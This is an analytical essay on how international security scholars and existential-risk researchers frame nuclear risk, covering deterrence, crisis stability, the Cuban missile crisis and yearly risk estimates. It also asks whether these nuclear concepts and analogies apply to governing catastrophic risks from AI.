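# How International Security Scholars Frame Nuclear Risk, and Whether Their Concepts Apply to Catastrophic Risks from AI

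## What security scholars and existential-risk researchers mean by nuclear risk

Nuclear risk is the chance that someone will detonate nuclear weapons, deliberately or by mistake, together with the harm that would follow. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Scholars of international security, a field of political science that developed alongside the American and Soviet arsenals, study nuclear risk as part of relations between armed states. They examine who threatens whom, with what forces, and what each government believes about the other. Existential-risk researchers are a younger and smaller group with roots in philosophy. They study threats to humanity's survival, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out where money and effort do the most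 good.

Security scholars usually say that the danger of nuclear weapons depends on the states that hold them. A hundred missiles may stabilize or destabilize relations between two rivals, depending on where the missiles are based and whether the other side could destroy them first. Existential-risk researchers are more likely to estimate the probability that a nuclear war happens within, say, a century, and the probability that humanity never recovers from it. Both ways of thinking now shape arguments about AI, because many researchers regard advanced AI as a danger on the nuclear scale and some governments have begun to draw on nuclear precedents. Whether those precedents suit AI depends on how the nuclear concepts work.

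### Deterrence and the forces behind it

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, either by making the act likely to fail (denial) or by threatening harm in return (punishment). Denial looked nearly hopeless against atomic bombs, and the American strategist Bernard Brodie built his case on punishment. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that the bomb favored only an aggressor with no retaliation to fear. He was responding to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb and who called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie reasoned that a state that destroyed its rival's cities and lost its own some hours later would have gained nothing worth the loss. He concluded that the American military, which had so far existed to win wars, must now make averting them its "chief purpose".

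Brodie held that deterrence requires the victim to know who attacked and still be able to strike back. He thought the idea that a victim might not know its attacker "almost too preposterous to be worth answering", since an attack would follow obvious hostility and the world had only two or three powers of the first rank. The attacker must also expect retaliation, though it can be far from certain of it. As a rough formula, an attack makes no sense when q × C is greater than G, where G is what the attacker hopes to gain, C is the damage it would suffer in return, and q is its own estimate of the chance of suffering that damage. If C is the loss of every large city, a small q is enough to deter. Brodie wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact". Because q is the attacker's belief, deterrence can fail when the attacker misjudges a well-armed defender, and it can succeed when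 the defender is bluffing.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who treated threats as a form of bargaining, added that a threat deters only if the adversary expects restraint to keep it safe. A state that expects to be attacked anyway has no reason to hold back.

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A state can own nuclear weapons and still lack it. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a teaching text, illustrates the problem with an example from 1941, when the United States kept B-17 bombers in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan. The aircraft were lined up for quick take-off, which made them an easy target, and Japan attacked them on the ground. President Kennedy made survivability a requirement in his 1961 budget message, which an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) treats as one of the most authoritative statements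 of American policy. He called for enough forces to survive a first strike, penetrate the attacker's defences and inflict unacceptable losses, and he wanted potential aggressors to know that the United States had them.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, showed how hard that is. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed the common belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancel each other out. The journalist Richard Rovere had suggested that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even if each bomber had its own base and a shelter that could withstand anything short of the crater itself, Wohlstetter put its chance of surviving at around one in a million. He listed six things a retaliatory force must do: operate safely in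 peacetime at a bearable cost, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, penetrate the defences, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters or evacuation. The attacker can look for the weakest of the six. Wohlstetter also found that American bombers flew for only about four per cent of the hours in a month, although many people thought that a third of them were in the air at any moment.

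Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two rivals has a second-strike capability against the other. Governments can be in this condition whether or not they want to be, and some have tried to escape it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates MAD's restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s, but adds that military planners have long considered counterforce attacks, which aim to cripple the other side's nuclear forces.

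### Crises, escalation and arms control

A first strike is most tempting to a government that expects to suffer one. Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose that neither side wants war. Let F be the loss a state expects if it strikes first, S the larger loss it expects if its rival does, and p its estimate of the chance that the rival is about to strike. The expected loss from waiting is p × S, so striking first looks better once p is greater than F ÷ S. If a first strike would cut the state's losses to a tenth of S, it looks better once the state puts the chance of attack above ten per cent. The rival can reason the same way, so each side's fear adds to the other's. If both arsenals can survive an attack, however, striking first barely reduces a state's losses, F is close to S, and striking first looks better only when the state is nearly certain of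 being attacked.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis has reason to strike first for fear of being struck. Strategic stability is the broader condition in which rivals feel no pressure to start or escalate a war they do not want. In his 1960 essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling recommended forces that can survive an attack as protection against "accidental" and "false alarm" wars as well as planned ones. Such forces give a government more time to decide because it can still retaliate later.

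Escalation, a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict, can be inadvertent, accidental or deliberate. It is inadvertent when, for example, a state bombs a radar station to help its aircraft without realising that the enemy relied on that station for warning of nuclear attack. It is accidental when a machine fails or an officer acts without orders. In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, no sane leader can credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy both countries, but a leader can deliberately escalate in ways that raise the shared risk of one and wait for the other side to back down. On this view, governments partly choose the chance of war during a crisis, which complicates any attempt to estimate it as a fixed annual rate.

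States that want only safety can still end up in such crises because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe and provoke a response. In the classic analysis, published in 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Where attack is easier and the forces look alike, even peaceful states will arm against each other. Nuclear weapons complicate the labels "offensive" and "defensive". A submarine whose missiles can hit only cities does not threaten the rival's deterrent, but a missile shield may, even though it is called defensive. The dilemma has continued since the Cold War. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the United States, China and Russia all upgrading their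 arsenals to close what they perceive as gaps in deterrence.

Arms control is cooperation between adversaries to make war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for, as Schelling and Morton Halperin defined its aims in 1961. It differs from disarmament because an agreement could make war less likely without removing any warheads, for example by replacing vulnerable missiles with well-protected ones. The more modest forms of arms control are confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or a rule about notifying missile tests, which aim to prevent unintended war. More ambitious agreements need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. How reliable the checks must be depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. If all states gave up the bomb and one secretly kept it, that state would have a monopoly, so Brodie wanted the safeguards for any ban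 to be almost completely effective. Two states that each keep thousands of warheads able to survive an attack can tolerate a little cheating.

### Existential risk and its arithmetic

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for example through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that never ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, and the philosopher Toby Ord popularised it in *The Precipice* in 2020. By this definition, a nuclear war could be the worst event in history and still not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt civilisation.

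In 1984 Derek Parfit, whose work lies behind much of this thinking, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between the first two, but Parfit saw it between the last two, because killing the final one per cent would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. Deterrence theory has little use for his comparison because it focuses on the difference between peace and nuclear war.

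Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of the present. Bostrom showed in 2013 how much value this view can place on a tiny reduction in extinction risk. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives to come. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Critics answer that this gives people who may never exist the same weight as people who do, and that nobody can measure so small a change in the probability of an unprecedented event. The second objection is the bigger problem for policy, because such calculations will favour almost any project whose backers can claim a tiny effect on extinction risk.

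Effective altruists choose causes by importance (how much good solving the problem would do), tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort it already attracts). One common version multiplies the good done by solving one per cent of the problem, the percentage solved for each one per cent increase in resources, and the percentage increase in resources from one more dollar. The product is the good done per extra dollar. One more dollar is a large percentage increase only where little has been spent, so a smaller problem can outrank a bigger one that already receives a lot of money.

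The three tests give different answers for nuclear weapons. Importance depends on how likely a war is and whether its climatic effects could end civilisation, both of which researchers dispute. Neglectedness depends on whose spending one counts. *Philanthropy and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Thomson and Ingram, 2022), written for the European Leadership Network, a body of security practitioners, estimates that nuclear issues received less than one per cent of the previous year's philanthropy on peace and security. About 60 per cent of the nuclear funding came from the MacArthur Foundation, which was about to leave the field. Yet Thomson and Ingram suspected that donors thought the field was crowded and that Western campaigners could not influence Moscow or Beijing. Governments do spend heavily on nuclear security, though they put their own security first, so a donor might reasonably conclude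 that independent work is neglected even though nuclear weapons as a whole are not.

### Where the two approaches part and where they meet

Most security scholarship is concerned with the state, and existential-risk research with humanity, so the two fields judge failure differently. A war that kills fifty million people but leaves civilisation standing is a total failure of deterrence. To a strict longtermist, it matters mainly for its victims and for its effect on the chances of a worse catastrophe later. The difference in concern also leads to different time horizons. Security scholars consider days for a crisis and perhaps thirty years for a weapons programme, while existential-risk researchers consider centuries or more for the future of the species.

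The difference in method probably causes more misunderstanding. Security scholars look for mechanisms in historical cases and in models such as Wohlstetter's, and many of them distrust numerical estimates for events that have never happened. Existential-risk researchers use numbers because they have to compare different risks, and without a common measure they cannot say whether the next million dollars should go to preventing nuclear war or pandemics. A defence ministry can use a causal account of crisis stability to decide which missiles to move, and a foundation can use a probability of extinction to help rank its causes, but neither method is useful for the other purpose.

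The two groups also prefer different remedies. Security scholars tend to favour survivable forces, communication between rivals and treaties, and many regard deterrence as a remedy too. Existential-risk researchers also consider measures in case a war happens, such as keeping it too small to threaten civilisation or preparing to feed the survivors. Thomson and Ingram, in what they admit is caricature, suggest that nuclear specialists see donors as too attached to the survival of the species in the abstract and not moved enough by the humanitarian instinct to prevent a catastrophe.

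Security scholars and existential-risk researchers each disagree among themselves. Within security studies, Stewart (1967), in *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, argued that deterrence depends on the enemy believing that one is able and willing to strike first, which is nearly the opposite of crisis stability. Other scholars doubt deterrence altogether. Ward Wilson uses the history of bombed cities to argue that threats to destroy cities seldom sway leaders at war. Nina Tannenwald attributes much of the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 to a taboo, a shared belief that using them is wrong. Other critics accept that deterrence usually works on rational leaders, but argue that this is not enough because machines and people make mistakes. Existential-risk researchers disagree over whether nuclear war should be a top priority, and over whether to work against any nuclear war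 or only the largest.

The two communities also overlap in subject matter, people and funding. According to Thomson and Ingram, Ord and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, both regard great-power competition, which security scholars also study, as a bigger source of existential risk than all natural hazards combined. They cite Ord's estimate that war between great powers accounts for about a tenth of a total existential risk of one in six by 2120. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, brought together established security scholars and a former OpenAI researcher. The RAND initiative behind it lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn among its funders, all of them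 close to effective altruism or to concern about existential risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and the papers disagree enough that a shared position is hard to identify.

Expertise spreads more slowly between nuclear policy and AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism, interviewed two security specialists about AI and nuclear deterrence and heard that nuclear experts are not always up to date with the latest AI developments. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy describes a programme that took nuclear policy specialists to the San Francisco Bay Area for a week to meet the people building AI.

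### How to judge whether a nuclear concept transfers

Because the fields borrow so much from each other, nuclear terms are common in AI policy, and their presence is weak evidence that the concepts apply. In this report, a nuclear concept transfers to AI when the conditions that make it work also hold for AI. Judging whether a concept transfers means listing the conditions it needs, as Wohlstetter did with his six hurdles, and then checking each one against AI as it currently exists. General resemblance is not enough, because two technologies can both be powerful, dangerous and useful in peacetime while one of them lacks the single feature on which deterrence depends.

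Brodie's first condition, which he could take for granted, was that the victim would know its attacker, and it holds for only some attacks on AI projects. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers attacks on projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A large missile strike on such a project would be obvious, but a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might stay covert, and a state that cannot identify the culprit cannot easily threaten to punish it. A proposal that relies on punishment therefore needs to specify which kind of attack it is meant to deter.

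| Concept | What it needs in the nuclear case | What to check for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by punishment | A known attacker, a believable threat, safety for a rival that holds back | Can a state tell who sabotaged a project, or who built a forbidden system? |
| Second-strike capability | Weapons that survive any attack and can still devastate the attacker | What would a state retaliate with after losing its AI projects? |
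| Crisis stability | Little to gain from striking first | Could a short lead in AI give one side a lasting advantage? |
| An easing of the security dilemma | Forces that rivals can recognise as defensive | Can outsiders tell civilian AI from military AI? |
| Arms control | A shared interest in restraint and something that inspectors can count | Which parts of AI development can an inspector see and measure? |

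If a condition that a nuclear concept depends on does not hold for AI, the inquiry need not end there, because the nuclear conditions did not all hold at the start either. Wohlstetter called deterrence "the product of sustained intelligent effort", and governments spent decades and large sums on missile submarines, hardened silos and warning systems to achieve it. Researchers therefore also need to ask whether anyone could create the missing condition for AI, at what cost, and how soon.

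Deterrence, and most of the theory built on it, depends on a decision-maker who can weigh a threat, and no such effort can supply one. Much of the worry about AI concerns loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A threat may persuade a government not to build a dangerous system, but it cannot repair a flaw in a system that the government already runs and believes to be safe.

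### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Officials already use nuclear analogies for AI without waiting for such tests. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and the following year the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Academic researchers use these analogies just as freely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI, and sorts them into four problem areas. Hatz selected the works by searching scholarly databases, preprints and policy reports.

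The first area is the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. Hatz cites Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, whose secrets reached Soviet spies. Ord concluded that an AI project could not count on secrecy to gain time for last-minute safety work. The second area is security strategy, including races and deterrence. It includes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The third is international institutions and agreements. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where the lessons come more from power stations than from bombs. Regulators require power station operators to show in advance that their risks stay below a set threshold. "The nuclear analogy" is thus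 several analogies, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. For example, the objection that AI is not a weapon does not refute a lesson from reactor safety.

Hatz mainly argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. She finds three uses for it. Nuclear history provides concepts and theories for describing strategic competition. It also offers lessons about what not to do, and a difference between the fields may itself be the lesson. Finally, it widens the range of policies people will discuss, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing the most dangerous technology of their day to an international body.

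The cautionary and imaginative functions seem safe enough on these terms, but the claim about concepts needs more care. Hatz's leading example, a proposal that adapts MAD to rival superintelligence projects, goes beyond vocabulary because it includes a prediction that states will hold back. That prediction is only as reliable as the conditions it depends on. Her review also excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations, so it would probably have left out a sceptic who simply dismissed the comparison as worthless. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but it does not establish whether the lessons they draw are right. Hatz herself reports a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, two historians of the 1940s proposals, that nuclear history is a single case.

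Sceptics point to specific differences between nuclear weapons and AI. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce enough for governments to control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* finds that no input to AI is as easy to keep from others, though computing power comes closest. It also points out that a first bomb changes a country's standing immediately, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that intelligence agencies can notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing borders, whereas little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. These differences are strong reasons not to copy non-proliferation policy, but weaker reasons not to borrow from other fields, such as the study of accidents.

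Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of a leading AI company, who can decide alone to release a model that might harm millions. She finds the analogy helpful insofar as it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. But a launch kills people directly within the hour, whereas a released model causes harm later, when people misuse it. A rule requiring a second signature, as some members of Congress want for the first use of nuclear weapons, would therefore slow down a reckless executive but would not prevent users from misusing the model after its release.

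LaRoche and Panda (2026) are similarly cautious in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast conversation between two nuclear policy specialists about why leading figures in AI so often compare it to the bomb. They argue that the harder and more urgent work is to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks. Even this sceptical argument draws on a nuclear precedent, since they say the same was true of nuclear weapons. Two weeks earlier, in *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) had recommended that anyone hoping to verify limits on AI study the long and difficult history of nuclear verification. His advice is mostly about method. He recommends getting the tedious definitions right, not planning around the worst case, and beginning the technical preparation now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely.

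## How the Cuban missile crisis is used to judge the chance of nuclear war

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval quarantine of the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Two weeks after the flight, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Security scholars study the crisis to learn how leaders use the danger of war to put pressure on each other, and how they survive it. Existential-risk researchers use it to judge how often such crises end in war, because they have little other evidence.

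The two leaders could not see much of the danger at the time. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), a collection of declassified records, counts 59 days of crisis instead of the usual thirteen, because Soviet warheads reached Cuba on 4 October and stayed until 1 December. American intelligence never detected the warheads in Cuba. Four Soviet submarines had also sailed for the area, each with one nuclear torpedo.

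On the night of 27 October one of these submarines, B-59, surfaced among American warships to recharge its batteries. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. They met searchlights, cannon fire and aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead. The National Security Archive (2022) reconstructed what followed from Soviet submariners' recollections. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

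This famous story rests on limited evidence. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the night only once, in 1997, when he said a commander could have ordered the dive and left out his own part. The men who reported the order had not witnessed the exchange on the tower. Even in Arkhipov's cautious account, a captain with a nuclear weapon could not tell for a minute or two whether he was under attack.

### Danger as a tool of policy

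Security scholars still usually interpret the crisis through Schelling's account of brinkmanship, in which leaders deliberately raise a shared risk of war. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott retell his analogy of two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other, because both would fall. But either can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and the one who cares less about the quarrel will give way first.

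Arithmetic shows why this becomes a contest in taking risks. Suppose a leader would lose V by giving way and D in a nuclear war, and expects to win the dispute if he holds out and no war follows. If the risk of war is r, his expected loss from holding out is r × D, so holding out is better than giving way as long as r is less than V ÷ D. A leader who thinks losing the dispute would be a fiftieth as bad as nuclear war should hold out until the risk reaches two per cent. If his rival thinks it would be a hundredth as bad, the rival should give way at one per cent. Each therefore has a reason to push the risk past the other's limit while keeping it below his own.

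On this reading, the quarantine worked because it made shooting at sea more likely, and Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to accept that risk. Danger is then partly a policy tool, because governments can raise it to win a concession or lower it by making one, and a crisis with no risk of war would give neither side leverage.

This theory doesn't explain some of what happened in 1962 well. The risk aboard B-59 gave neither side leverage, because neither leader knew about it while they were bargaining. Kennedy's estimate of the odds also makes it hard to see his actions as a calculated gamble. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019), Kennedy told an aide soon afterwards that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. By the arithmetic above, a risk of one in three makes sense only if the dispute mattered at least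 a third as much as a nuclear war. Yet in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025), Glaeser finds it scandalous that the two governments came to the brink of war over relatively minor gains. Kennedy either misjudged the odds or took a far greater risk than the stakes could justify.

Pauly and McDermott think the theory is wrong to leave out the people who make the decisions. Robert Powell had earlier objected that a threat can leave something to chance only if somebody eventually does something irrational, which he thought implausible. Pauly and McDermott find it quite plausible, because leaders under stress can act from fear, anger or humiliation. In their account, accidents matter because someone must decide how to respond to them, and nobody can be sure what another person will decide. Savitsky's few minutes on the conning tower are a good example of this.

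Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, gives luck a much larger role. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017), he reviews research on how poorly anyone can predict or control a nuclear crisis, and argues that governments have become overconfident because they failed to learn from past ones. As Weiner (2023) describes the disagreement, most accounts of near misses suggest that deterrence "fails safe" because cooler heads prevail and safeguards work, while Pelopidas sees the good outcomes as coincidences. The B-59 incident supports both readings. Arkhipov showed skill, but nobody had assigned him to that submarine, rather than one of the other three, to guard against a panicking captain.

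Others see caution as more dependable. D'Ambruoso, writing for the think tank Defense Priorities, argues that fear of nuclear war still restrains the states that have the bomb, and cites the war in Ukraine as evidence. The two views can be reconciled. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, points out that airline passengers owe a safe landing mostly to skill and partly to luck, and that planes still occasionally crash. The useful question is how likely skill is to fail.

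### From one crisis to a yearly risk

The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that came up tails. If every toss had landed flat immediately, one could infer that the coin was heavily weighted towards tails, but in 1962 it teetered on its edge before falling. A near miss is therefore evidence about the risk, and researchers need it because they can infer only a limited amount from the absence of nuclear war. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would have been 44 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been 92 per cent. Someone who initially thought those two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Much higher rates are less plausible, because at 3.7 per cent a year or more, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been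 less than 5 per cent.

A rough estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war multiplies how often crises like Cuba occur by the chance that one ends in war. Cuba is the only crisis of that gravity in 81 years. With the lower of Kennedy's odds, one in three, the yearly risk is about 0.4 per cent. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote 26 years later that the chance of war had been no more than one in a hundred, which gives about 0.01 per cent. Scouras considers the two men's judgements arguably the most compelling available, because both had managed the crisis. He thinks either figure can be defended, depending on how seriously one takes incidents like the one on B-59. He reports that Hellman's estimate for a future crisis of this type is between one and two in a thousand a year.

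A small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up over time. If the chance of war is p every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of avoiding war for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one war is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk (p) | Chance of war within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
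| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Kennedy's judgement of the risk during the two-week crisis therefore leads to a chance of nuclear war of about 34 per cent over the next century, and Bundy's leads to about 1 per cent.

A constant p is only a convenience. When the risk changes from year to year, the chance of avoiding war over the whole period is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each year. In a century with ninety calm years at 0.1 per cent and ten crisis years at five per cent, the chance of war is 45 per cent, and the crisis years account for about 85 per cent of the accumulated risk. A government that wanted to reduce that risk would do better to avoid or calm crises than to make calm years slightly safer. When p is uncertain, the chance of war should be calculated for each possible value and then averaged. If constant yearly risks of one per cent and 0.1 per cent seem equally likely,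 the chance of war over a century is the average of 63 and 10 per cent, or about 36 per cent. Averaging the yearly rates first would give 42 per cent, which is too high.

Policy can change p directly. Halving a one per cent annual risk lowers the chance of war over a century from 63 to 39 per cent. But governments do not always know which policies would lower p. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* describes a case in which the United States destroys all its nuclear weapons overnight. A nuclear war might then do less damage, but a global war would probably become more likely. Scouras has the same worry about arms reductions in general, because deterrence depends partly on fear of the worst outcome. Leaders who practise brinkmanship raise p deliberately.

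### What experts have estimated

In 2005 the office of the US senator Richard Lugar asked specialists for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world in the next ten years. The 79 replies ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The most common band was 1 to 9 per cent, chosen by only 18 people, and there was an odd second peak at 50 to 59 per cent. Scouras faults the survey for doing nothing to control bias and for not recording respondents' reasons. He also doubts that any one person is an expert on everything the question involves. No such attack happened in those ten years, which rules out the answer of 100 per cent but does little to show whether 5 or 50 per cent was a better estimate.

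A later survey asked a more precise question. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong records on other questions to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert answered five per cent and the median forecaster one per cent. Spread evenly over the period, those answers come to roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year, between the rates implied by Kennedy's odds and by Bundy's. The question excluded smaller nuclear attacks, so the answers are not directly comparable with those given to Lugar.

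Individual estimates vary just as widely. Most of those that Scouras collected from the 2000s concern nuclear terrorism. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear attack on an American or European city at 20 per cent a year, or about 90 per cent over a decade. David Albright, who studies nuclear proliferation, put the chance of nuclear terrorism at less than one per cent over ten years. The nineteen years since Garwin's estimate are evidence against it. If his figure had been right and constant, the chance of no such attack in that time would have been about one in seventy. Graham Allison and William Perry, a former US defence secretary, each put the chance at 50 per cent within a decade, and a decade without an attack is only weak evidence against that.

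The Doomsday Clock of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the best-known public indicator, misses short crises because its editors reset it only every few years. Scouras notes that the Cuban crisis came while the clock showed the danger falling, and the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow came when it showed the least danger of all. If most of the risk lies in a few weeks of crisis, the clock is a poor guide to p.

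### Whether nuclear war is only a matter of time

Rendall argues that, barring major change, nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run, and that we can conclude this without a precise estimate of the risk. He accepts that past frequencies cannot supply a rate, but thinks theory and history suggest the yearly risk is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. In his view, human control of the weapons does not change the conclusion, just as a city with ten murders a year will almost certainly have another within the decade even though every murder is a human choice. A chapter from the Global Governance Forum (2024) also concludes that nobody can rely on deterrence indefinitely, because military organisations follow rigid routines and leaders misperceive each other.

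Whether a small yearly risk makes nuclear war likely depends on the period considered. Even a yearly risk of one in 5,000 is proportionally closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. But at one in a hundred, war becomes more likely than not after 69 years, while at one in 5,000 that takes nearly 3,500 years, by which time nuclear weapons may be obsolete. The political scientist Joseph Nye raised this possibility in 1986, remarking that over eight thousand years humanity might have other concerns. Rendall replies that the record of the Cold War does not suggest we have nearly that long. This reply is reasonable, but it depends again on how one judges the near misses, and on whether one accepts Kennedy's figure or Bundy's.

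Near-certainty also requires that the risk does not keep shrinking. If it began at one per cent and fell by three per cent of its value every year, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 28 per cent. Rendall's proposals aim at such a decline. He wants research on stable peace, which already seems to hold within Western Europe and North America, to buy time until nuclear weapons become irrelevant. His prediction therefore assumes that governments carry on as they are.

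He expects them to do just that. He calls deterrence a "front-loaded good": nuclear states enjoy the status and protection now, while much of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. If the risk of war is 0.1 per cent a year, a government with a five-year term faces about a 0.5 per cent chance of war. Each generation may be right, by its own interests, to leave the problem to the next. Voters do not press the matter either. In two surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent, yet in mid-2022, with Russia at war in Ukraine, they named inflation as the country's most serious problem. A defence minister and a longtermist could therefore agree on p and still disagree about whether to keep the weapons.

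### The case against reducing risk

Pelopidas has also attacked the policy that seems to follow from all this, reducing the risk step by step. As disarmament stalled, a diplomatic programme became popular in which governments identify the ways a nuclear war might start and agree on limited measures against each. *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction* (Pelopidas and Egeland, 2024) argues that this programme requires knowledge nobody can have and makes officials overconfident. The programme also gives too little guidance. Their summary of the article on OUPblog, *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, observes that people have invoked risk reduction to justify deep cuts in arsenals, but also new weapons and a return to nuclear testing. As long as nobody can measure the risk, analysis cannot settle such disputes. A state that relies on Schelling's kind of threat also needs some of the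 risk to remain.

They do not object to hotlines or electronic locks on warheads. They advise supporters of such measures to argue for them directly, from moral commitments or a general ethic of restraint.

Defenders of risk reduction can answer some of these criticisms. The Italian institute IAI (2020) had already conceded that limited knowledge makes risk assessment a "moving target", but argued that the work must continue. The charge of overconfidence does not apply to all such work, since one aim of Chatham House's *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (2023) is to reduce overconfidence among decision-makers. That aim looks more pressing if McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, is right that leaders of newer nuclear powers often face few institutional checks on their biases. The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose argument appears in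 Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, treats reducing risk and abolishing the weapons as steps on the same path rather than as alternatives.

The charge that risk analysis gives too little guidance is harder to answer. Scouras, who favours more analysis, admits that experts often do not know whether a proposal such as cutting arsenals would raise or lower the risk. Pelopidas and Egeland therefore seem right that analysis offers too little guidance on such contested measures. But their alternative also depends on judgements about risk, even if nobody puts a number on them. Someone who wants missiles taken off high alert out of restraint must still believe that this would not make war more likely.

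### Percentages for AI catastrophe

AI researchers and executives now estimate "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected some of these estimates in September. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, said 99.99 per cent. Elon Musk said around 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, gave no figure but thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said 10 to 20 per cent and added that anyone who gives a number is "just making a wild guess".

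The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, thinks these figures confuse risk with uncertainty. Risk means that the distribution of outcomes is known, as in a lottery. He classes existential threats as uncertainty because there are no past cases from which to build such a distribution. He says that quoting a percentage for them, as one would for a lottery, creates "an illusion of precision". He does not dismiss the danger, and he accepts the numbers if everyone reads them as degrees of personal confidence.

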